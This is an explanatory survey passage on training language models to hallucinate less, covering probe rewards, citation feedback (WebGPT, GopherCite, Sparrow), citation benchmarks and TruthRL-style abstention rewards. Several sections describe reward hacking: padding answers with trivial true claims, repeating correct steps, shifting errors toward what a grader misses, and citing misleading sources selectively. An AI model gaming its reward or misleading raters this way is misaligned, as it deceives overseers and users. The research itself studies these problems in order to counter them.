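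When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score its retractions and corrections, and the reward is their score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. Training therefore rewards the model for repairing flagged claims, not for writing accurate answers initially. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma cannot gain undeserved reward by changing its own internal activity. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

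The paper reports 58% fewer hallucinations. For every 100 in the original model's answers, the complete system had this effect:

| | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Avoided because the trained model makes fewer | 10 |
| Avoided after the system inserts corrections while the model is writing | 35 |
| Resolved by the corrections and retractions themselves | 13 |
| Remaining | 42 |

Only ten percentage points of the 58% reduction come from the trained model running on its own. The other 48 depend on live monitoring, in which the probes check the answer as the model writes it and the system inserts corrections. After a correction, the model tends to write the rest of the answer more cautiously. The 58% figure also relies on best-of-32 sampling, where the model writes 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim and the probes help choose one. Without this sampling, the reduction is only slightly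 smaller.

Even without reinforcement learning, the original Gemma had roughly 31% fewer hallucinations with the live monitor and inserted corrections. Training therefore seems to have added more to the complete system than the ten points in the first row, because it also improved the repairs. But a developer who deployed the trained model without the monitor would get only the 10% reduction. The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so that reduction did not come from saying less.

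The monitor missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those the monitor caught. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the rest of the answer degenerate.

### Padding answers with true statements

A model can lower its error rate by adding true statements as well as by removing false ones. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the Baichuan-M3 Team's report on a medical model, describes adding true statements as a way to game a penalty based on the share of wrong claims. Suppose an answer about chest pain makes 50 claims and 10 are wrong, an error rate of 20%. If the model adds 50 true but trivial claims, such as that the heart pumps blood, the error rate falls to 10% and the penalty halves, but the patient still gets all 10 errors. Without adding claims, the model would have to correct five errors to get the same reduction.

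Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. When they added a reward for detail to the reward for precision, precision rose from 69.7% to 74.5%. Unsupported claims also rose slightly, from 10.1 to 10.5 per answer, so the whole gain in precision came from about eight more supported claims per answer. The answers also did worse when GPT-4o judged them. The researchers found that the added claims were general statements that were less relevant to the question.

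Baichuan counters padding by grouping claims with similar meanings and counting each group once. If the 50 trivial claims only restate five points, the error rate becomes 10 in 55, or 18%, so padding helps little. The method also weights each claim by how closely it matches the most similar sentence in the answer. The developers expect this to concentrate the penalty on errors in core statements. The weighting looks less reliable than the grouping because it compares claims with the answer, not with the patient's question. A trivial claim that has its own sentence could still get nearly full weight.

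A strict penalty can also make a model too cautious, so Baichuan reduces it for answers that do poorly on a separate checklist of clinical quality. The penalty is almost zero below a quality score of 0.75 and applies almost in full above 0.95. This protects a model that is still learning, but it can also give a worse answer a slightly higher reward. By the published formula, an answer with a quality score of 0.95 and 20% errors gets a total reward of 0.75, while one with a score of 0.80 and 40% errors gets 0.77.

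Speeding up fact-checking can introduce errors. Baichuan stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims with similar meanings, which cuts searches by about 85%. The developers acknowledge that the system can treat claims with slightly different drug dosages as the same.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits padding more directly by combining a list of facts prepared in advance with a reward for general quality and a penalty for length.

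### Scoring the reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding only the final answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that two popular reasoning models were less precise than comparable models without this training. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7% for precision, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 55.0%. Li and Ng (*The Hallucination Dilemma*, 2025) found the same pattern on TruthfulQA and two other tests. They examined 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 incorrectly, and traced most of the errors to false reasoning steps.

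Li and Ng's remedy, called FSPO, checks every sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither, as with a remark like "Wait". The reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. FSPO also addresses a weakness of basic GRPO, which gives every part of an answer the same advantage, by reversing the advantage for individual sentences where needed. If an answer has an advantage of +0.8 but one of its sentences is false, training makes that sentence less likely and the rest more likely. If an answer has a negative advantage but one of its sentences is true, training makes that sentence more likely and the rest less likely.

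*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea for small models that answer questions about a supplied passage. Here a hallucination is a statement that the passage doesn't support. When their method, FaithRL, finds an unsupported step, it cuts the reasoning there and has the model continue from the last supported step. Training can then compare two continuations of the same beginning. The table shows averages over five sets of questions for Qwen3-1.7B. "Faithful" is the percentage of final answers that the passage supports, and the other column is a score for how closely their wording matches a reference answer.

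| | Faithful | Match with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| FSPO | 90.2 | 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 91.5 | 73.7 |

Rewarding only the final answer made this model less faithful to the passage, with almost no gain in correct answers, while FaithRL improved both faithfulness and correctness. With a different small model, rewarding only the final answer made the answers more faithful but the reasoning less faithful.

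Models can also game scores for individual steps by writing correct sentences that add nothing to the reasoning. Nie and colleagues therefore reduce the reward when a sentence closely resembles an earlier one. Without this penalty, average faithfulness for the other small model fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. Removing the restarts had a much larger effect, lowering it to 67.2%.

A model's own answers can replace outside evidence in some cases. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, examined questions that two versions of Qwen3-4B got wrong because of a hallucination in their reasoning. In nearly 70% of cases, the model stated the fact correctly when asked about it separately. This agrees with Hu, Tong and colleagues' finding that models can go wrong even when they know the relevant facts. Hu, Hu and colleagues' training method compares each reasoning step with other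 sampled answers to the same question and gives more credit to steps that agree with them. On HaluEval, a test of choosing the factually correct answer, it raised the base version's score from 48.0% to 52.4%. FSPO, which uses outside evidence, reached 54.3%. Checking for agreement can't catch an error that the model repeats in every answer.

### Testing with the training checker

If the same checker provides the rewards and evaluates the trained model, a higher score may only mean that the model has learned to make errors the checker misses. The experiments differ in how well they guard against this.

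| Experiment | Checker in training | Checker in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | VeriScore run with Llama 3.3 70B | Original VeriScore, run with two other models |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, looking for contradictions | GPT-4.1 models, and known answers to short questions |
| Prasad and colleagues | Probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels | Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same prompts and tools |
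| Nie and colleagues | HHEM-2.1, a hallucination detector | Qwen3-32B, and reference answers |
| Yu and colleagues | Their own trained grader | The same grader |

Yu and colleagues report that their full method, which rewards good writing only when the grader finds no hallucinations, lowered Qwen3-4B's hallucination rate on a question-answering test from 3.29% to 1.02%. They caution that the same grader was used both to train the model and to measure the result. On a separate human-labelled test, the grader detected only 72% of the responses that contained hallucinations, and only 61% of such responses among summaries. If training shifted the model's errors towards the kinds that the grader misses, the measured rate would fall while the true rate stayed the same. They also ran each experiment only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

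The probes' results have a milder version of the problem. Gemini never scored the model's repairs during reinforcement learning, but the probes were trained to reproduce its verdicts, so the final test would also miss any mistakes they copied from Gemini. However, Prasad and colleagues audited labels and repairs by hand.

Testing with a different language model from the one used in training removes errors peculiar to one checker, but not errors that both share. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' training and test checkers split answers in the same way and search Google, so a false claim that is common on the web could pass both. The researchers acknowledge that they did not have people check the results, because of the cost. Human checks can considerably change the measured gain. In Tian and colleagues' earlier work with DPO, precision on medical questions rose by 27 points according to the automatic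 checker but by 18 according to people.

The strongest check in the table is the multiple-choice GPQA test that Chen, Asai and colleagues used. A simple program compares the model's choice with the known answer, so the model can't improve its score by fooling a language model grader. Wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, mostly because the model declined to answer more often.

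## Feedback on answers that cite sources

Automatic fact-checkers look for evidence after a model has written its answer. In an older approach, the model quotes the source it used, and human raters judge whether the quoted passage supports the answer rather than whether the answer is true. For example, few raters know whether the domestic goat's ancestors originally came from western Asia, but most can compare that claim with a quoted sentence about early goats and a wild ibex of that region.

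In the earlier calculation, b was the chance that an evaluator approves a wrong answer. Quotations should lower b, because a model that invents a detail usually has no passage to quote in support of it. Feedback would then reward accuracy more and persuasiveness less. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) also expected raters to agree with each other more often, since it is easier to write clear rules for judging whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true.

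### Three early systems

WebGPT was OpenAI's GPT-3 with a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and copy extracts from a page as references. After browsing, it wrote an answer using only the question and its extracts, which it cited. The researchers first collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

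Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. They didn't have to research the subject themselves. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge, and the instructions made unsupported information the most important thing to look for. Raters also judged how trustworthy the references were. One comparison still took about ten minutes, and most of the 56 contractors had a university degree.

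The raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did without references. This is no evidence that references made people agree more, but the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, and the final rating covered usefulness as well as how well the sources supported the answer.

Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-64. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. New raters preferred the system's answers, with citations removed, to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

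Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) gave raters less to read in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their system, GopherCite, used the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. GopherCite sent the question to Google and supported its answer with one quotation from a page in the results. The system restricted quotations to text that appeared word for word on the page, so the model couldn't invent one.

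Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable and relevant reply, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer can meet only one of these criteria. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. Its quotation supported this claim, but the answer wasn't plausible because it didn't explain why. Asked when the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave an exact date in 1977, which was plausible but unsupported because the lines it quoted contained no date.

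To train GopherCite, the researchers prompted Gopher to write tens of thousands of example answers instead of paying people to write them. Contractors rated the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 good ones. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs, using only raters whose preferences had closely matched the researchers' own. On 115 short factual questions, raters found 80% of the best GopherCite system's answers both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% of human annotators' answers paired with their source passages from Wikipedia. On 121 questions that needed an explanation, GopherCite reached 67%.

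GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" whenever its best answer had a low reward score. When it attempted 70% of the short questions, more than 90% of its answers were plausible and supported. Good answers fell from 80% to about 63% of all the questions, and bad ones fell from 20% to about 7%. Declining 30% of the questions at random would have left 56% good answers, so the reward scores partly separated good answers from bad. They did this better than the answering model's own probabilities.

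Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, extended the method to conversations. Their system, Sparrow, used DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. At each turn, raters chose among four replies, two with an extract of up to about 500 characters from a web page and two without evidence. Sparrow therefore learned from their choices when to search as well as what to write. Sparrow and the raters agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a turn needed evidence. A separate reward model penalized Sparrow for breaking any of 23 rules, such as a ban on financial advice.

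When Sparrow gave evidence with a factual reply, raters found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with GopherCite's. When both models were tested under the same procedure on GopherCite's explanatory questions, Sparrow scored 54% and GopherCite 59%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Separating search from feedback

All three systems combine a search engine with human feedback, so comparing them with a plain language model can't show which of the two helped. The imitation-only versions are a better baseline because they also search but have had no reinforcement learning and don't use a reward model.

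Search helped even without a reward model. On TriviaQA, a set of short quiz questions, a version of GPT-3 got 58.7% right from memory and 69.5% when it also received the output of the imitation-only WebGPT. On questions with no overlap with the training set, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 52.4%. Nakano and colleagues didn't report TriviaQA results for the version with a reward model, so it's unclear whether feedback would have raised accuracy further.

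The table below shows the percentage of the DeepMind systems' answers that raters found both plausible and supported. In the last two columns, the system wrote several answers to each question and a reward model picked one. It picked from 64 answers for GopherCite (16 for the 66.9% figure) and 8 for Sparrow.

| | Imitation only | After RL | Imitation, best of several | RL, best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
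| GopherCite, short questions | 50.4 | 60.9 | 80.0 | 74.8 |
| GopherCite, explanations | 36.4 | 46.3 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| Sparrow | 57 | – | 76 | 78 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised GopherCite's scores by about ten points, while picking the best of several answers from the imitation-only model raised them by 19 to 30 points. Combining reinforcement learning with this selection brought no consistent further benefit. WebGPT showed the same pattern. Raters preferred best-of-64 answers to single answers from the imitation-only model 68% of the time, and they preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to those same single answers 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves less to choose from.

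Most of the gain therefore came from using people's judgements to select answers, which doesn't change the model and isn't feedback training in the strict sense. It also takes a lot of computation, since the system has to generate up to 64 answers to return one. But the result shows that the reward models had learned to recognize supported answers, which is necessary for training on their scores.

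Some of the gain from selection comes from more searching. GopherCite based its candidate answers on different search results, and each of WebGPT's 64 attempts could visit different websites. The reward models were therefore choosing among sources as well as answers.

The baselines aren't free of feedback either. GopherCite's imitation-only model copied answers that raters had approved, and Sparrow's copied replies that raters had preferred. WebGPT's learned from people's demonstrations, so it comes closest to a baseline without feedback. But the size of WebGPT's gap depended on how much effort went into the baseline, since careful tuning of the imitation-only model closed much of the gap that the researchers had originally seen between it and the reinforcement-learning model.

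A reply can be supported by its source and still be false, so Glaese and colleagues also fact-checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a prompted Chinchilla that couldn't search. They rated 63% of Sparrow's factual replies as true, compared with 44% of Chinchilla's. Counting "mostly true" replies raises Sparrow's figure to about 80%. The people who held the conversations found Sparrow trustworthy 69% of the time and Chinchilla 54%, so trust rose by roughly as much as accuracy. But the researchers knew which system they were rating, since only Sparrow showed evidence. The two systems also differed in both search and feedback training, so the comparison can't show how much feedback alone improved accuracy.

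On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about popular misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, compared with GPT-3's earlier 58% and 21%. WebGPT almost always attempted an answer, so its higher scores didn't come from declining to answer more often. Nakano and colleagues reported no TruthfulQA score for the version trained only by imitation, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from search or feedback.

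Larger WebGPT models also did better than smaller ones, which was not true of GPT-3. But the largest picked its answer from 64 attempts and the smallest from 4. Evans and colleagues calculated that the largest WebGPT used about 3,700 times as much computing power to answer a question as the smallest. For GPT-3 models of the same sizes, the ratio was about 230. The improvement may therefore come as much from the extra attempts as from size.

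On TruthfulQA, GopherCite's answers were true and informative 22.2% of the time, only slightly more than the 21.2% for Gopher without search. The share of answers that were true fell from 31.0% to 22.4%, because GopherCite answered questions that Gopher had avoided. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to the same questions plausible and supported. GopherCite's developers did not try to filter out unreliable websites, whereas WebGPT's raters judged how much they trusted each source. This may explain some of the difference between the two systems, although nobody tested it.

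### Supported but false

On TruthfulQA, GopherCite gave some false answers that raters marked as supported. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest they knew these answers weren't literally true, so clearer instructions might fix such cases.

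Menick and colleagues point to a deeper problem with the format, which is that some true answers are hard to support with a quotation. A model could quote an article debunking the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, but no web page is likely to state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. Other true statements can't be supported by any short quotation. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model would have to list every president's occupation.

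A model can also cite evidence selectively, for example by quoting a study that found an effect and leaving out several that failed to replicate it. Raters and GopherCite's reward model are given only the quotation, so neither can detect the omission. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their training rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable.

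WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions in a question. In a small test on 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, it seemed to give inaccurate answers more often when the question assumed the false belief, as in "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", than when the question was neutral or sceptical. It also relied on an unreliable website when it told one questioner that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support medical or financial advice that its rules prohibited, and sometimes to support stereotypes. These were early signs that models might learn to mislead raters, but they don't prove that the models had done so. Later experiments did find fabricated and selective evidence in arguments that models wrote after RLHF.

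An invented example shows how selection could undo the benefit of citations. Suppose a model can find a misleading passage for 20% of its wrong answers. Raters approve 90% of those answers, but only 10% of wrong answers without such a passage, so they approve 26% of wrong answers overall. If training teaches the model to find misleading passages for half of its wrong answers, the overall approval rate for wrong answers rises to 50%. In the earlier calculation, where 60% of answers were right, this was the point at which becoming more convincing raised approval as much as becoming more accurate did.

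Both teams proposed debate as a remedy, but neither tested it in these papers. In a debate, one model supports a claim and another looks for evidence against it, so the rater would see the failed replications as well as the original study. Debate would also help with some claims that a quotation can't support. The claim about presidents would stand if the opposing model failed to name one who had worked on AI. Menick and colleagues caution that statistical claims would need something stronger. They also say a fixed list of trusted websites wouldn't be a complete solution, because even Wikipedia has errors and no list would cover every subject.

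### Rewards for citations

In recent work, developers have replaced human judgements of support with scores from language models or known answers. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward for models that search the web and write research reports. A program splits the report into claims, and a language model rates how well the cited extracts support each one: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The method combines this rating, r, with a score for the precision of the citations, p, into 2rp/(r + p), and averages the result over all claims. The citation reward is

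0.6 × (average claim score) + 0.4 × (share of cited sources that exist in the search results).

Suppose a report makes two claims. One cites an extract that fully supports it and gets a claim score of 1. The other cites a real but unrelated extract and gets 0. The reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. If the second citation pointed to a source that wasn't in the search results, the reward would be 0.5. Deleting the second claim would raise it to 1. The formula therefore discourages invented sources and unsupported claims, but a report that cited only real, irrelevant extracts would still get 0.4. Once a model always cites real extracts, all its reports get that 0.4, so only the claim scores distinguish the good ones from the bad.

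*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights. It instructs the judging model to check whether the extract supports the statement, not whether the statement is true. The instructions describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to part of the extract, which favours close copying. They also allow a "partially supported" statement to contradict the extract in a small part. If such a statement receives half credit, as in *DR Tulu*, answers can be rewarded despite some of the errors that citations are supposed to expose.

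Other researchers base rewards on known answers instead of a judge's opinion. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B to fill in a missing citation in a scientific text. The model can take up to five actions, such as running a search or reading a result, and must then choose a paper it has found in the Semantic Scholar index. It gets 1 point if its choice matches the paper the original author cited and 0 otherwise. These rules prevent the model from inventing a reference. But it gets no credit for a different paper that supports the text equally well, and if the author cited the wrong paper, training rewards the same mistake.

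*MCite-RL* (2026) adds a score for the accuracy of the answer, so a well-cited wrong answer scores lower than a well-cited right one. Its model answers questions about visual documents and marks the part of the page it relied on. The citation score is the area shared by the marked region and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. Marking the whole page therefore earns only 0.1 if the correct passage fills a tenth of it. This directly rewards both support and truth, but it works only where developers already know the right answer and where it appears.

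### Real sources that don't support the claim

A citation to a real source can be as misleading as an invented one if the source doesn't contain the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures the two failures separately, using 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. A language model adds two follow-up questions to each, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. Another model then looks up the citations, reads the full text where it can, and checks that each source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

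The table shows the results for research questions, as percentages of the claims checked. The last column, calculated by subtracting reference failures from all hallucinations, is the share of claims that cited a real source but still failed.

| | Reference failures | Unsupported content | All hallucinations | Real source, failed claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
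| With web search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 47.2 |
| With web search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 46.2 |

Search removed most of the references that didn't exist or had wrong details. It also more than halved Claude's unsupported claims, but they were still about four times as common as its bad references. For GPT-5.2, search hardly changed the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. With search on, a user who only checked that GPT-5.2's sources existed would have missed nearly nine tenths of its hallucinations.

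Fan and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because many research papers are PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model might find the right paper but see only a summary of it, then fill in the details. Claude's failure rate was probably lower partly because it cited more encyclopaedias, which are easier to read, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Rewarding a model for supported claims could similarly push it towards whatever a short extract can confirm.

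Averaged over all four subjects, search cut Claude's hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2 Thinking's from 53.8% to 38.2%. But Claude did slightly worse with search on programming, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on law. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation.

These rates measure whether sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Claude with search gave incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. The judging model also makes mistakes. In a check of about 120 claims from only ten answers, it agreed with people on 87.9% of its decisions about content. Even two postgraduates needed around ten hours for that check, because they had to understand the papers first.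 Judging whether a technical source supports a claim can still require an expert.

*HalluHard* compares the same models with and without search. Claude and GPT-5.2 had already finished their feedback training in both conditions, so the comparison can't measure whether that training made them better at using sources. To measure the effect of a citation reward, a developer would have to test one model with search before and after training it on that reward, and check both whether its claims are true and whether the cited sources support them.

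## Rewards for admitting uncertainty

When a model has neither a source to cite nor a fact to recall, the most truthful response is "I don't know". Training that rewards only correct answers makes models say this less often. Some researchers instead score "I don't know" above a wrong answer, and others reward the model for accurately stating how confident it is. Both changes make models much less likely to be confidently wrong. Their effect on the number of correct answers depends on the model and on whether it has documents to read.

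### Training that removes refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned one point, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned nothing. They tested the models on unanswerable questions before and after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also refused less often.

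One test problem was adapted from a competition question in which someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The researchers removed the statement that the numbers start from 1, so the question no longer has a single answer. A model trained only on correctness assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

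Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by altering ordinary problems. Only "I don't know" earned the point on the unanswerable problems. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent.

| | Trained on correctness only | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, unanswerable word problems | 8 | 85 |
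| Refused, unanswerable factual questions | 9 | 99 |
| Right, school maths (GSM8K) | 90 | 85 |
| Right, harder maths (MATH-500) | 72 | 72 |
| Right, 2023 competition problems | 57 | 50 |

The 99% is less impressive than it looks because that test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. All the answerable tests were in maths, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues' reward also gives nothing for declining a sound problem that is too hard for the model. It therefore mainly teaches models to spot faulty questions, although the researchers conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge.

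The remedy also reduces the number of correct answers, and the loss grows with the share of unanswerable problems in the training set. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, the average maths accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 36% to 25%. About 13% of the altered problems were also bad examples that failed a manual check.

### Scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer

TruthRL, a method from Meta and two American universities, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. By the earlier formula, declining scores better on average when the model's chance of being right is below 50%. For comparison, the researchers trained other models with a two-valued reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know".

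Both versions use GRPO, so training favours answers that score above their group's average. The table shows each answer's advantage in three invented groups of four.

| Group | Response | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 declined | Wrong | 0 | −0.25 |
| | Declined | 0 | +0.75 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 declined | Right | +1.50 | +1.25 |
| | Wrong | −0.50 | −0.75 |
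| | Declined | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 declined | Right | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| | Wrong | −1.00 | −1.25 |
| | Declined | −1.00 | −0.25 |

With the two-valued reward, declining to answer and answering wrongly always have the same advantage. The model learns nothing if no answer in the group is right, and if one is right, training discourages declining as strongly as it discourages wrong answers. In the real experiment, the model trained with this reward soon stopped declining almost entirely.

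The three-valued reward separates the two. Declining becomes more likely when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, and less likely when right answers are in the majority. *TruthRL* describes every group with at least one right answer as discouraging abstention, but the middle group in the table shows that this isn't quite so. (The method also divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the sizes but not the signs.)

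### Right, wrong and declined answers after TruthRL

The researchers trained each model on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested it on other CRAG questions and on three benchmarks it hadn't trained on: Natural Questions, where each question is about a single fact, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several. They ran everything twice, once with the model answering from memory and once with retrieved web pages or Wikipedia passages in the prompt. They always instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Another language model compared each reply with the reference answer.

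They compared TruthRL with these other ways of training the same model:

- SFT on the reference answers.
- R-Tuning, which is SFT with "I don't know" as the answer to any question the model got wrong in all of 256 attempts.
- RFT, which is SFT on the model's own reasoning. The researchers picked reasoning that led to the right answer or, for questions it never got right, to "I don't know".
- RLHF.
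- RLKF, a form of reinforcement learning that encourages refusals outside the model's knowledge.

The table gives percentages of all questions for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four benchmarks. The declined share is 100% minus the shares of right and wrong answers.

| | From memory: right | Wrong | Declined | With documents: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
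| SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| RFT | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 | 37.7 | 53.5 | 8.8 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 7.5 |
| RLKF | 24.9 | 34.7 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 27.6 |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

When the model answered from memory, TruthRL cut wrong answers by 32.6 percentage points, but right answers also fell slightly, so the whole improvement came from declining to answer. When the model was given documents, wrong answers fell by 35.3 points and right answers rose by 6.7, so new correct answers account for about a fifth of the fall in errors. With documents, right answers rose on all four benchmarks, including the three that the model hadn't trained on.

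The two-valued reward produced the most right answers in both settings, but for different reasons. From memory, the untrained model attempted 85% of the questions and got 37.7% of those right. After training with the two-valued reward, it attempted all of them and got 36.7% right. It gained correct answers by guessing more often, and most of the extra guesses were wrong. With documents, the model's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 41% to 52%, so it had become better at finding answers in the text. TruthRL achieved a little under half of this gain in correct answers, and its error rate was 29 points lower than with the two-valued reward.

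In *TruthRL*, RLHF training lowered Llama's accuracy by 11 points and increased its errors when it answered from memory. This loss can't be clearly attributed to training on human approval, because *TruthRL* only cites InstructGPT's method for this baseline and doesn't specify the reward. Readers therefore can't tell whether the raters were people, what they were asked to judge or whether they could check the answers. The loss was also specific to one model and setting. With documents, RLHF gave Llama more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the other main model in the study, changed by only about a point when it answered from memory.

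TruthRL reduces errors more consistently than it increases correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with documents, errors fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.6% to 37.6%. For the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, errors fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while correct answers barely changed, from 50.7% to 50.9%. The paper describes this larger model as competitive with GPT-5, which got 28.3% of the same questions wrong but 65.1% right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that developers of the leading reasoning models don't document their reward functions, so it isn't known whether OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a similar penalty.

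Training on fresh answers seems to matter. The researchers also used DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred reply to questions outside the model's knowledge. When given documents, Llama 3.1 8B still answered wrongly 51.1% of the time after one round of DPO. Repeating DPO with new pairs reduced errors to 31.7% by the third round, but a fourth round raised them to 42.8%. A fixed list of unknown questions goes out of date as the model changes, which may also explain why adding such a list didn't improve TruthRL.

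### Whether the model declines the right questions

TruthRL's model declined more questions, but mostly ones that it would have got wrong. When it answered from memory, its accuracy fell only from 32% to 31%, whereas declining the extra questions at random would have cut it to about 19%. Its gain in truthfulness therefore doesn't come only from answering fewer questions.

The TruthRL model's behaviour on the hardest questions supports this. It declined to answer 24% of all CRAG questions with documents, but 84.5% of those in a subset chosen because almost no method could answer them correctly. It got the other 15.5% of the subset wrong, while models trained with SFT or the two-valued reward answered nearly all of it wrongly. But this subset can't show whether the model refuses needlessly, since declining is almost always the better response there.

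The researchers looked for needless refusals by changing the reward for declining. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with documents, in percent. The second column is the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than declining, and it follows from the earlier formula.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
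| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 increased refusals by 8.6 points and lowered correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again increased refusals by another 9.7 points and lowered correct answers by 6.1 points, so nearly two thirds of these additional refusals replaced correct answers. This is about what the formula predicts, because a model that moves its threshold from 50% to 75% starts declining questions it has a 50% to 75% chance of answering correctly.

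*TruthRL* recommends a reward of 0 for declining to answer because that setting scores highest when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. This score uses the same weights as the recommended reward, so it favours the model trained with that reward. If declining earned half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 to 49.2, so the best setting depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the reward for declining adjustable.

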